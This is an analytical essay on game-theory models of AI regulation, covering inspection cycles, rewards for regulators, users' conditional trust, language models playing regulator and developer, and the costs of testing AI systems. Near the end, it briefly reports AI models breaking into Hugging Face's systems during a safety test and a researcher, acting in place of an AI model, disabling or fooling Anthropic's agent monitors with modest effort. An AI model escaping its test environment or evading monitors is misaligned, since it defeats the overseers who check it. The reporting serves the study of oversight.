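What the government rewards also matters. A flat payment of more than c_R + v for every proper check would cover the regulator's costs even when it had to punish someone. Regulators would then always check, and if all users adopted, developers would comply as long as u exceeded c_P. But the government would have to distinguish proper checks from cursory ones. Catching an unsafe developer proves that the regulator looked, whereas a clean report could mean either that the developer is safe or that the regulator didn't check. Rewarding catches avoids this problem, but the rewards stop when compliance is high.

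### Compliance, neglect and relapse

The population doesn't settle at two thirds and one third. Alalawi and colleagues found that it keeps going round in a cycle, which is easiest to follow from a good starting point, where developers are safe and regulators check:

1. Checks find nothing, so each one costs a regulator 0.5 and earns it nothing. Regulators that stop checking do better, and others copy them.
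2. With few checks, an unsafe developer earns 4 and a safe one earns 3.5. Unsafe building spreads.
3. Offenders are now common, so a check that costs 0.5 often brings in 1.5. Regulators start checking again.
4. An unsafe developer that meets a working regulator earns 2.5, while a safe one earns 3.5. Safe building spreads, and the checks find less and less.

Nobody makes a mistake, because each regulator that stops checking is right that its last few inspections wasted money.

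Alalawi and colleagues call this a stable limit cycle, meaning a single loop that nearby paths approach. When all users adopt, however, the equations produce a family of closed loops, and the starting point determines which one the population follows. With the values above, the quantity y²(1 − y)z(1 − z)² stays constant, so the population remains on its original loop and never settles at the resting point. For example, if 90 per cent of developers are safe and half of regulators check at the start, the share of safe developers swings indefinitely between about 32 and 92 per cent, and the share of regulators who check swings between about 8 and 68 per cent.

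The resting point still gives the averages over a full loop. The safe share ends each loop where it started, so the average gain from building safely must be zero, which requires an average checking share of c_P/u. The same reasoning for regulators gives an average safe share of 1 − c_R/(b_fo − v). The table above therefore describes long-run averages, though the industry may be far from them in any particular year.

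If the penalty doubles while the population is at the resting point, safe building immediately becomes more profitable and spreads. Regulators then find fewer offenders and check less, and developers eventually return to building unsafely. Over the whole cycle, an average of two thirds of developers still build safely. The temporary improvement could matter a great deal if regulators are slow to react, but the model can't show how long it would last because its unit of time doesn't correspond to months or years.

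### When unsafe systems do net harm

So far every user has adopted, but users may not if the risk factor ε is negative. At the resting point they gain on average as long as y + ε(1 − y) is positive, which requires ε > 1 − (b_fo − v)/c_R. With c_R = 0.5, the limit is −2, so users tolerate an unsafe system that does up to twice as much harm as a safe one does good. If the cost of oversight doubles to 1, the limit becomes −0.5. Expensive oversight reduces both the share of safe developers and the amount of danger users will accept.

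Within this limit there are two long-run outcomes, the cycle with universal adoption and a state in which nobody adopts, checks or builds safely. Between them lies another resting point, at which

- the share of users who adopt is x = c_R(1 − ε)/(b_fo − v),
- the share of safe developers is y = −ε/(1 − ε), and
- the share of regulators that check is z = c_P(b_fo − v)/[u·c_R(1 − ε)].

When ε = −0.5 and the other parameters take their usual values, half of users adopt, a third of developers are safe and two thirds of regulators check. This mix is unstable, so a population near it tips towards universal adoption or none. A higher cost of oversight raises the level of adoption at this tipping point, which probably makes it harder for a new and distrusted technology to gain users.

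The 2024 preprint's formula for z wrongly leaves out c_R, which in the example gives a checking share of one third instead of two thirds. Since only half of users adopt, a developer would then face an average penalty of 0.25 for saving 0.5, so it would have a reason to cut corners and the point could not be an equilibrium. The preprint also states that b_fo must be smaller than v at that point, when it must be larger.

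The third mistake would matter more if anyone relied on it. In one state of the model, all users adopt, all developers are safe and no regulator checks. The preprint lists this state as stable when the risk factor is negative, which would be ideal because developers would stay safe without oversight. But a single developer that cuts corners in this state saves c_P and runs no risk, so others copy it. The state's eigenvalues measure whether small disturbances grow or shrink, and one of them equals c_P. Since c_P is positive, the disturbance grows. The preprint uses this argument to call the same state unstable when the risk factor is positive, but the risk factor doesn't enter that eigenvalue, so the argument also applies when it is negative.

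None of these slips affects the main conclusions, which also appear in the abstract of the journal version, published in the January 2026 volume of *Applied Mathematics and Computation*. There, Alalawi and colleagues say that rewarding regulators produces some safe development and some trust if the technology is not too risky. In the simulations with 100 players of each kind, a negative risk factor prevented adoption altogether under the reward scheme, even when the cost of oversight was low. Those simulations introduce new strategies one at a time, and a single careful developer or diligent regulator can't restore adoption when no users are adopting the technology.

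### Police and speeding drivers

Economists and political scientists have studied this problem for decades as inspection games, in which one side chooses whether to obey a rule and the other chooses whether to spend resources on checking. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, used the example of drivers and traffic police. Drivers prefer to speed if no police are about and to keep to the limit otherwise. The police prefer to enforce the limit if drivers are speeding and to save the effort if they are not. For any fixed pair of choices, one side would do better by switching, so in the only equilibrium both sides mix their strategies.

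In that equilibrium, the share of drivers who speed depends only on the payoffs of the police. It equals what the police lose by patrolling among law-abiding drivers, divided by the sum of that loss and what they gain by enforcing the limit against speeders. With the AI model's payoffs and all users adopting, this share is c_R/(b_fo − v), the same as the unsafe share we found above. The reward model with universal adoption is therefore equivalent to Tsebelis's game.

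Tsebelis argued that people misjudge penalties because they overlook that the police respond to what drivers do. He called this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint. People think of the police as they think of rain. Someone who minds getting wet more should carry an umbrella more often, since the chance of rain stays the same however many people carry one. A higher fine makes speeding less attractive at first, but the police notice the improvement and patrol less, until speeding is as common as before. Rewards for good behaviour fail in the same way.

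He applied the argument to regulated industries, with companies as the drivers and an agency as the police, and concluded that fines don't affect how often companies break the rules in equilibrium. The way to reduce violations is to change the agency's payoffs. In a note, he allowed one exception, where companies break the law whatever the agency does and accept the risk of losing in court. The AI model has the same exception when the penalty is smaller than the compliance cost.

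### How far to believe it

Tsebelis's empirical support was thin, and he called it indirect. Studies had found that the frequency of enforcement affected crime, but they had found no consistent effect from the size of penalties. He relied on a 1978 review for the National Academy of Sciences that judged the evidence insufficient to confirm any deterrent effect. But if penalties had a moderate effect, studies using noisy crime data would likely miss it. As Tsebelis noted, legislatures also tend to raise penalties when crime rises, which would hide a real deterrent effect.

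Laboratory experiments test the theory more cleanly, because the experimenter sets the payoffs. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which models one AI system auditing another as an inspection game, summarises earlier experiments. Inspectors inspected less when punishment was higher, as the theory predicts, but offenders also responded to the penalty more than they should have in equilibrium. The prediction about regulators therefore holds up fairly well, but the claim that penalties don't change offenders' behaviour looks too strong.

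Two political scientists criticised Tsebelis's theory a year after he published it. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990), William Bianco argued that the game should be a repeated one, and Peter Ordeshook argued that it needs more than two players and that Tsebelis had made technical errors. Tsebelis defended his original analysis.

Bianco's objection is especially strong for AI because an AI regulator would deal with the same few large developers year after year, whereas a traffic officer will probably never meet the same driver twice. The regulator could keep checking in quiet years, at a loss, to build a reputation that deters those developers later. The model of Alalawi and colleagues excludes this possibility because it draws a new developer and a new regulator at random for every round. But a reputation for checking takes years to produce benefits, and an agency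 head who faces an annual budget and a five-year term may leave office before then.

Ordeshook's point about the number of players is less damaging here. Alalawi and colleagues add a third player, the user, and the result stays the same as long as users adopt regardless of how regulators behave. It changes if users refuse to adopt when the regulator is idle, a policy called conditional trust, because an idle regulator then loses its revenue from adoption.

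### A regulator that cannot stop checking

A better reply to Tsebelis is to remove the regulator's freedom to relax by fixing a minimum enforcement rate in law. He considered a similar case, in which the police choose an enforcement rate and drivers react to it. If the rate is above the equilibrium level, he argued, drivers stop speeding and the police want to cut patrols. If it is below that level, everyone speeds and the police want to increase them. He concluded that no other rate can be an equilibrium. But this assumes the police can still change the rate after they see how drivers respond. If the law sets a minimum in advance, they can't cut patrols below it when drivers behave well, and the argument no longer applies.

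In the AI model, when all users adopt, a developer gains from building safely if uz is greater than c_P, where z is the share of cases the regulator checks. Requiring the regulator to check slightly more than c_P/u of cases, which is one third here, therefore makes safe building the better choice for every developer. The table compares this requirement with the alternatives.

| Policy | Cases checked | Safe developers | Cost of checking per case |
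|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Check when it pays (long-run average) | 33% | 67% | 0.17 |
| Fixed rate, just above one third | 33% | 100% | 0.17 |
| Check everyone | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |

The fixed rate achieves full compliance for about a third of the cost of checking everyone. It takes hardly any more checking than the regulator would do on average if it were free to choose. The free regulator checks in bursts, starting after unsafe building has spread and stopping once the checking has worked. The government also pays no rewards under the fixed rate, since there is nobody left to catch, while the free regulator collects a reward in about one case in nine.

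If the law commits the regulator to a fixed rate of checking, the difficulty becomes its budget rather than its motives. A higher penalty becomes useful again, because doubling it halves the rate that the law has to require. The cost of oversight no longer determines how many developers are safe, only how much the regulator has to spend. Even at c_R = 1.5, where a regulator free to choose gives up, checking at a fixed rate of one third keeps every developer safe for 0.5 per case. At c_R = 5, the same rate would still work, but it would cost about 1.67 per case, which is a lot for an agency that earns 4 per adoption.

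A self-interested regulator might welcome such a law. Where unsafe systems do net harm and no regulator checks, users don't adopt, so the regulator earns nothing. If the law made it check a third of cases and users adopted, it would earn about 3.83 per case. A promise to check wouldn't work, because the regulator would gain by breaking it once users had adopted.

### Setting the rate

One third is the minimum checking rate under ideal conditions, but there are reasons to check more. Developers who learn by copying one another respond slowly when safety has only a small advantage. Under the replicator equation, the safe share takes about 44 units of time to rise from 10 to 90 per cent if the regulator checks 40 per cent of cases, and 4.4 if it checks everyone. Low adoption also weakens the threat of punishment, because the model's penalty applies only to developers whose systems users have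 adopted. If half of users adopt, the regulator must check two thirds of cases, and if fewer than a third adopt, even checking everyone isn't enough. A new industry with low adoption therefore needs more checking than an established one.

Inspectors also miss things. If a check finds unsafe development with probability d, the required rate rises to c_P/(ud), which is 42 per cent for d = 0.8. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of how quickly detection can fall. An auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls (the safeguards it must maintain) and spots a faulty one 80 per cent of the time. The chance of finding a given fault in one audit is therefore 0.8 × 8/20, or 32 per cent. Three annual audits raise it to 69 per cent, but by then the company has saved three years of compliance costs. With the penalty of 1.5 from the AI model, auditing every developer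 this way would produce an average penalty of 0.48, just short of the 0.5 that a developer saves by developing unsafely.

The same book describes an existing legal commitment to auditing. India's data protection rules require "significant" data fiduciaries, a class of organisations that handle personal data, to undergo an independent audit every year, whatever the last one found. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that the frequency of audits matters less than the detection rate, and recommends better detection and better-targeted samples over more auditors. In its own formula, however, inspecting 10 per cent more controls helps exactly as much as raising the detection rate by 10 per cent. The recommendation therefore depends on the book's claim that automated checks improve detection at almost no extra cost. That claim is more plausible for checking access logs than for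 finding dangerous abilities in an AI model.

If the law sets the checking rate even slightly too low, the checks deter no one. When it requires checks in 30 per cent of cases, the average penalty is 0.45, so every developer prefers to save the 0.5 that safe building costs, and the regulator spends its money to no effect. The same happens at 40 per cent if safe building costs 0.7. A regulator that was free to choose its rate would at least respond to the violations. A sensible law would therefore set a minimum checking rate but no maximum, so that the regulator could check more often when it found violations.

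The regulator should also commit to a probability of inspection rather than a timetable, because a developer that knows the date can be careful only that week. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of policy that an auditor can announce in advance: a fixed schedule, random draws from a published distribution, and a rule that takes account of earlier reports and audits. Under the second, the company knows the odds but not the dates. Under the third, the published rule can increase checks on suspicious companies, so the number of audits depends on how each company behaves. The benchmark assigns no payoffs to either side, so it can't show which policy is cheapest, but a guaranteed minimum of random checks, with more for suspicious companies, fits the inspection game well.

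Someone still has to make the regulator keep its commitment. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* notes in its survey of the theory that handing the monitoring to a supervisor with separate rewards can restore a commitment the principal cannot make. It also lets the supervisor and the company collude, and bounties for private auditors carry a similar danger. A court or parliament can supervise a public agency, but it can count inspections much more easily than it can judge them. Under a quota, the cheapest way for an agency to comply is to read each developer's own safety report and record that as an inspection, which costs far less than c_R and catches nobody.

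## How cheap must oversight be for users' trust to sustain it?

Conditional trust might let users make a regulator do its job even though they have no legal power over it. Alalawi and colleagues include conditional trust in one version of their three-population model, where they assume that everyone can see a regulator's reputation in advance and that users adopt an AI system only if that reputation is good.

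When a conditional user meets an idle regulator, all three players get what they would get if the user refused the system. When the regulator checks, the payoffs are the same as in the version with catch rewards. If x now stands for the share of users who trust conditionally, the regulator's average gain from checking is

−c_R + x·b_R + x(1 − y)(b_fo − v).

The new term is x·b_R, the adoption revenue that a regulator keeps by doing its job. Unlike a catch reward, this revenue doesn't depend on catching anyone, so a regulator can profit from checking even when every developer is safe.

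### Two conditions for lasting trust

Suppose all users trust conditionally, all developers build safely and all regulators check. This state is stable if nobody who departs from it does better:

- A user who refuses to adopt gives up b_U, so refusal doesn't spread.
- A developer that cuts corners saves c_P but pays the penalty u, so safe building survives if c_P < u.
- A regulator that stops checking saves c_R but loses b_R, so checking survives if c_R < b_R.

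Alalawi and colleagues omit the stability analysis for this version, but both conditions follow from their equations. The state is stable when its three eigenvalues, −b_U, c_P − u and c_R − b_R, are all negative. The catch reward doesn't appear because there is nobody to catch, so the government no longer has to pay it. With b_R = 4, a regulator that spends 3.9 on oversight still earns 0.1 more than an idle one.

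If the penalty is smaller than the compliance cost, regulators can end up always checking while developers pay the fine and continue not to comply. Conditional users don't prevent this, because they respond to the regulator's effort rather than its success. If unsafe systems are worth something to users, this state is stable as long as c_R is below b_R + b_fo − v.

### Stuck without trust

A population may never reach the good state. Suppose no user trusts, no regulator checks and no developer builds safely. A regulator that starts checking pays c_R and earns nothing, since there are no users. A developer that starts building safely pays c_P for a product that nobody adopts. A user who switches to conditional trust still adopts nothing, because no regulator is checking, and so neither gains nor loses. Imitation therefore eliminates regulators that check and developers that build safely, and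 it does nothing to spread conditional trust.

When all developers are unsafe, checking breaks even only if the share of conditional users reaches c_R/(b_R + b_fo − v). If b_R is 4 and the catch reward just covers the cost of punishment (b_fo = v), this share is one eighth when c_R is 0.5 and three quarters when c_R is 3. The cost of oversight can therefore keep a regulator from getting started even when it is below b_R.

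The risk factor ε matters at this stage because the regulator in the model fines an unsafe developer without withdrawing its system. The early conditional users therefore receive εb_U. If ε is positive, they do better than people who refuse, and others copy them. If ε is negative, they do worse until enough developers are safe. When ε = −0.5, more than a third of developers must be safe.

In the equations, the outcome depends on where the population starts. Suppose that at the start half of developers are safe and half of regulators check, with c_R = 0.5, ε = −0.5 and the same break-even reward. If 30 per cent of users initially trust conditionally, the population reaches full trust, safety and checking. If only 10 per cent do, safe development declines too quickly for users to benefit, and trust collapses. With ε = 0.2, starting with 10 per cent is enough to reach full trust, safety and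 checking.

A regulator that could keep unsafe systems off the market would protect those early users. But it would earn no adoption revenue until some developers complied, so it would need other funding until then.

### Cheap and expensive oversight in simulations

Alalawi and colleagues also simulated conditional trust, again with 100 players of each kind and b_R at 4. With c_R at 0.5, conditional trust led users to adopt, developers to build safely and regulators to check at every level of catch reward they tried. This held even with a negative risk factor, where catch rewards alone had failed.

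These populations left the state without trust by chance. While regulators are idle, conditional users do exactly as well as refusers, so the number of conditional users drifts at random. If there is one conditional user among 99 refusers, there is a 1 per cent chance that the whole population will eventually become conditional users this way, after which regulators do better by checking. The simulations measure how much time the population spends in each state over a run so long that this is bound to happen. They are good evidence that trust lasts in the model once it exists, but a government can't use them to estimate how long trust would take to emerge.

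With c_R at 5, a regulator that checks a safe industry earns 4 − 5 = −1, so it stops. When the risk factor was negative, trust, safety and checking never emerged. When it was positive and the catch reward was large enough, the population went round in the same kind of inspection cycle as under catch rewards. (In describing these runs, the preprint once calls a negative risk factor "low risk", contrary to its own definition.)

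Conditional trust helps a little. When all users trust conditionally, the average share of unsafe developers over a cycle is (c_R − b_R)/(b_fo − v), so adoption revenue in effect cuts the cost of oversight from 5 to 1. A net catch reward of 3 would then leave a third of developers unsafe on average, whereas without conditional trust that reward would be too small to make checking worthwhile. But users adopt only when the regulator checks, which is still one case in three on average.

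Conditional trust can also reduce adoption. Suppose ε = 0.2, so that an unsafe system is worth 0.8 to a user instead of 4. Without conditional trust, everyone adopts unsafe systems and gets 0.8. With it, users don't adopt because the regulator can't afford to check, so they get nothing. Alalawi and colleagues present this as a loss, which it is for users. But if each unsafe system also did more than 0.8 of damage to other people, society would be better off without it.

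### Users who don't look, or look and get it wrong

The condition c_R < b_R assumes that an idle regulator loses all its adoption revenue, because users in this version of the model can only trust conditionally or refuse, and cannot adopt regardless of what the regulator does. Suppose instead that everyone adopts when the regulator works, but only a share q refuse when it is idle. An idle regulator then loses only q·b_R, and the condition becomes c_R < q·b_R. At the low cost of 0.5, it is enough if one user in eight refuses when the regulator is idle.

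Keeping those users attentive is harder. While every regulator does its job, attentive and inattentive users get the same benefit, so imitation does not preserve attention. If finding out about the regulator takes any effort, attentive users do slightly worse than the rest and their share shrinks.

Bashir and colleagues found a similar problem in their model, where users pay to monitor developers directly over repeated encounters. In one set of calculations, the penalty for unsafe building was 0.1 and safe building cost 0.5, so fines alone couldn't deter anyone. When monitoring was cheap, users' checks kept developers building safely. When each check cost 0.5, an eighth of the benefit of a safe system, users stopped checking well-behaved developers, who then cut corners until users started checking again. When each check cost 1, adoption collapsed.

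Users may also misjudge the regulator. If they are wrong with probability e in either direction, the condition becomes c_R < (1 − 2e)b_R, which also follows from the payoffs Balabanova and colleagues use for commentators who judge regulators without investigating them. Users need to be right just over 56 per cent of the time when oversight costs 0.5, and more than 87 per cent of the time when it costs 3. The higher figure seems a lot to ask of people judging an inspection they never saw.

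A regulator's reputation also lags behind its conduct, especially if accidents are rare. Suppose a regulator can stop checking for D years before users notice, but must then check for R years without any adoption revenue before they return. It saves D·c_R and loses R·b_R. When c_R is 0.5, the regulator gains only if D is more than eight times R, but when c_R is 3, it gains as long as D is more than a third longer than R.

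Among other remedies, Alalawi and colleagues propose a public register of AI models, so that users know which evaluation belongs to which system. They also suggest that evaluators publish their tests in advance. Both measures would help users tell a proper check from a cursory one.

### Revenue that depends on adoption

If parliament fixes an agency's budget regardless of adoption, b_R is zero, so users can't punish the agency by staying away. If a share s of the agency's revenue depends on adoption, the condition is c_R < s·b_R.

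A regulator might value adoption even if it received no tax on sales. *Beyond Trustworthy AI*, a commentary on the European Union's AI Act, quotes the Act's aim to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". An agency judged by that aim would care about users' trust.

But a regulator that benefits from users' trust benefits just as much when that trust is undeserved. If a publicity campaign costs m and convinces users with probability f, an idle regulator can expect to earn f·b_R − m. Checking is then the better choice only if c_R < (1 − f)b_R + m. A regulator funded by adoption also has a reason to keep quiet about violations, because publishing them could drive users away. The model omits this incentive because its users keep adopting a system even after the regulator catches its developer. Checking also loses the regulator revenue if strict oversight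 makes developers move abroad, a possibility that Alalawi and colleagues leave to future research.

When a system has many users, conditional trust can sustain more expensive oversight than the model implies. The model pairs one user with one regulator in each round, but a single inspection can serve everyone who uses a system. Suppose an inspection costs £5 million and the regulator gains £1 from each user. The inspection pays for itself if skipping it would drive away more than five million users. A popular chatbot could lose that many, but a system that controls a few power stations has too few users, although its failure might do far more damage.

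### Users who can't refuse, and harm to other people

Many people have little choice about using AI. An employee may have to use whatever software the company installs. If only a share r of users can refuse, an idle regulator keeps the revenue from the others, and the condition becomes c_R < r·b_R.

The effects of these problems multiply. Suppose half the regulator's revenue depends on adoption, 60 per cent of users can refuse, and those users judge the regulator correctly 80 per cent of the time. The highest cost of oversight the regulator can afford is then 0.5 × 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.2) × 4, or 0.72. Each shortcoming alone would lower the limit by no more than 50 per cent, but together they lower it by 82 per cent. These numbers are invented, like those in the model, but the example suggests that c_R must be far below b_R before conditional trust is dependable.

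If an unsafe system mainly harms other people, users may have no reason to make their trust conditional. For example, a company's AI agent might work quickly but occasionally damage other firms' computer systems. The company's own risk factor may be close to 1, so it would lose money by waiting for a diligent regulator. If all users are in this position and act in their own interest, the regulator loses nothing by neglecting oversight, and even very cheap oversight isn't worth its cost. Conditional trust therefore works much better against bad medical advice, which harms the user who asked for it, than against cyberattacks on strangers.

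### Language models as regulators, developers and users

Researchers have tested the model's predictions using AI systems instead of equations. *FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) describes software that turns a game's rules and payoffs into written instructions, gives them to language models and records their choices. In well-known games, the choices varied with the language model used, the language of the instructions and the personality assigned to each player.

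*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* used this software for the three-player game. In each run, three copies of the same model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large, played the regulator, developer and user, and couldn't communicate. The experiments used the payoffs of Alalawi and colleagues, with c_R at 0.5 or 5 and ε at −0.1 or 0.2, and varied the catch reward. Games lasted either one round or ten.

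The table compares the one-round results under conditional trust with the evolutionary model.

| Cost of oversight | Evolutionary model | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Trust, safety and checking | Tends towards trust, safety and checking | Mostly no trust, safety or checking |
| 5 | None of these, or a cycle | Tends towards trust, safety and checking | Mostly no trust, safety or checking |

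Each language model's results match the theory at one of the two costs, but probably by accident, because neither model's general behaviour changed when the cost rose from well below b_R to above it. The experiment therefore does not support the cost threshold. Conditional trust also affected the two models differently. GPT-4o's players trusted and complied more with it than without it. At the higher cost, Mistral's players mostly trusted, complied and checked under ordinary trust, but did the opposite under conditional trust.

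The results changed again in longer games. With GPT-4o, developers and regulators started out cooperative but became less so over ten rounds, while users' trust stayed low. With Mistral, cooperation dipped and then recovered.

The researchers also gave one player at a time a personality, such as a strict or lenient regulator, in the one-round game with conditional trust, a cost of 0.5 and ε = −0.1. Most of these games ended without trust, safety or checking, even with GPT-4o, which had tended towards all three when no player had a personality. That earlier result is a poor guide to how a government agency would behave, since a line describing one player's personality can reverse it.

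*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* hypothesizes that the models' training data influenced their choices, for instance by reflecting public distrust of institutions. Even if this is true, the experiment would show how people write about regulators rather than how regulators behave. A language model playing a regulator does not have to pay staff or face lawsuits. Its instructions also state the payoffs, while a real agency has to find out what oversight costs and how users will react.

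Newer models might give steadier answers, but not necessarily more realistic ones. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews earlier research and notes that language models can reproduce some patterns of human behaviour in games. However, the results are sensitive to the instructions and the sample, and in some studies the models are more cooperative than people. The review also finds that models become more deterministic as they become more capable. A hundred identical answers from such a model would therefore provide little more evidence than one.

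No one seems to have published an independent replication of the three-player experiment. The closest match is the four-player study by Balabanova and colleagues, which uses the same software and two language models but adds a commentator and covers only one-round games. It came out a month before the three-player study, and most of the same researchers worked on both. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) extends the software to two standard cooperation games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Public Goods Game, but neither has a regulator.

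## What does it cost to oversee an AI developer?

Alalawi and colleagues define the cost of oversight, c_R, as the cost of developing rules and the technology to catch unsafe development. They give it values of 0.5 and 5, which aren't in dollars. A real regulator would pay for much of that once, however many developers it oversaw, but the regulator in the model pays it again in every encounter.

A more realistic model splits the cost into shared and per-developer parts. If a regulator spends F a year on resources it can use for every developer and a further m a year on each one, overseeing n developers costs F + nm a year, or F/n + m per developer. The table sorts the parts of oversight into these two categories.

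| Part of oversight | What makes it grow | Public prices |
|---|---|---|
| Getting access and information | Number of developers | None, since developers now grant access voluntarily |
| Designing tests | Mostly fixed, but tests wear out as AI systems improve | Some |
| Running tests | Number of models, and runs per model | Many |
| Expert staff | Partly fixed, partly the number of developers and models | A few hourly rates |
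| Secure facilities | Mostly fixed | None |
| Investigating | Number of suspected violations | None |
| Defending a sanction in court | Number of sanctions that developers contest | None |

In the model, a regulator pays v, the cost of punishment, only after catching someone, so v is in the last row. But a regulator that can't afford v has little reason to pay c_R, and a rich developer can make v large by appealing.

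### Running the tests

A single test run is cheap. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models a budget of 50 million tokens to attempt hacking exercises. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write, and developers charge for them. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. AISI's partner Irregular ran its own tests and paid up to $20 a run for most hard exercises and nearly $100 for a few.

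The cost grows with the number of runs. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, attempts each of its tasks six times, or about 1,000 runs per model, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. At AISI's average price per run, that would cost about $10,000.

Other published figures are similar. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects prices for many tests of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. One public leaderboard spent about $40,000 to run nine models once on each of nine tests, or about $4,400 per model. PaperBench, which tests whether an agent can replicate 20 research papers, costs about $9,500 per run.

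One run is rarely enough, because agents perform inconsistently. On one customer-service test, an agent's success rate can drop from 60 per cent on a single run to 25 per cent when it must succeed in all eight runs. Running the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. Higher spending doesn't guarantee a better measurement. On a web-browsing test, one set-up cost $1,577 and completed 40 per cent of the tasks, while another, with a different model, cost $171 and completed 42 per cent.

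Rare misbehaviour is much more expensive to find. If an agent does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, which costs $30,000 at $10 a run. If it happens once in 100,000 runs, the tester needs about 300,000 runs, which cost $3 million and cover only one kind of situation. At that rate, an agent that customers use a million times a day would still do something dangerous about ten times a day.

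### Paying people to sit the test

For comparison with AI models, METR pays skilled people to attempt the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's method, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. On all but the shortest tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. In a discussion under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the 2025 paper's authors said that METR had already spent over $150,000 on these attempts, in addition to what it paid for the tasks themselves.

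In early 2025, METR's *Contractor Software Engineers* publicly offered $100 an hour, a 50% bonus for success, and a further $100 per hour of the task's average length to whoever finished fastest. If three people all completed a task that took them eight hours on average, they would earn $2,400 in wages, $1,200 in success bonuses and $800 for the fastest, or $4,400 in total. At the same rates, three successful attempts would cost $22,000 for a 40-hour task and $88,000 for a 160-hour task. Failed attempts would add to these totals.

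The cost of METR's comparison rises in step with the length of the task, and the tasks have to get longer as models improve. Cheaper substitutes are less reliable. The contributor who wrote the *Notes* supplied one task to METR, and nobody METR hired finished it. METR therefore estimated its length mainly from the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited, and both of them were paid more if that number was higher. The contributor says they were honest, and found that removing all such estimates from the data hardly changed METR's results. A regulator whose findings could lead to a large fine for a company would probably face more questions about such a number than METR has.

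Some tests also need materials that are hard to buy. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the testing company EquiStamp was asked for a harder version of a popular hacking test, in which models would have to find serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said the company would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

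### What has no price

Testers currently pay nothing for access. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, and developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, according to METR's *Featured Research*. So the closest thing to an audit of a leading AI developer has no fee a regulator could use as a guide. Listed companies publish what they pay their financial auditors, but those auditors work to settled standards and don't have to design their tests first.

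Free access also has drawbacks. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Testers often share one connection with a cap on its use, and some now get days instead of weeks before a release, though a METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication (METR, 2026). METR understood this as a check for confidential material and changed none of its conclusions. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information, and it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A regulator with a legal right to information would avoid this dependence on the developer, but would have to spend money on lawyers.

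METR's $100 an hour is about $200,000 a year full-time, which gives some idea of what evaluators earn. Pay at developers is harder to compare because much of it is in company shares, which a public body can't offer.

Secure facilities have no public price either. The need for them became clear in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. A test site therefore has to contain the model and keep outsiders away from the test questions and the developer's secrets. Chan pointed out that it is hard for people to contain something much smarter than they are.

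The same goes for investigation, though there has been one useful trial of it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for serious misbehaviour. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, so a current model would find it very hard to do the same. Testing from outside the company could not have established either finding.

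### Cheaper every year, and dearer every year

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) estimates how fast the cost of running three standard tests changed between April 2024 and November 2025 for models with the same score. The cost for each model is the number of tokens it used multiplied by the lowest token price available at the time.

The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 a year on a test of advanced science questions and about 12 a year on a mathematics test. On a test of software repair it fell by a factor of nearly 5 a year, but the data are so limited that the true figure could be anywhere from a slight rise to a 32-fold fall. Gundlach and colleagues summarise the trend as a fall of 5 to 10 times a year. Ben Cottier's talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* gives a much wider range, from 9 to 900 times. Gundlach and colleagues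 attribute their lower figure partly to counting all the tokens a model uses, since newer models often cost less per token but use far more of them.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best model available rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The two trends are compatible. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many of them, the best score costs ten times as much as before.

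A regulator would feel both. Here is what happens to a set of tests that costs $100,000 today:

| What the regulator tests | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Models at today's level of performance | $10,000–20,000 | $1,000–4,000 |
| The best models available | $300,000–1.8 million | $900,000–32 million |

The upper end of the second row rests on a handful of record-setting models per test and is not a forecast. If running the best models became 18 times more expensive every year, their developers would soon run out of customers. Gundlach and colleagues found a much milder trend across all models, with the cost of testing staying level or rising.

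Still, the difference between the rows matters for the design of a law. A law might concern a fixed danger, such as the ability to guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The first models to come near that level are expensive to test, but later models at the same level are cheap to test. A regulator can save nearly all the money by waiting two years, but it will then find out about the danger two years late. More companies will also offer the ability as it gets cheaper. If the cost of a test falls to a fifth while six times as many models need testing, the total cost rises.

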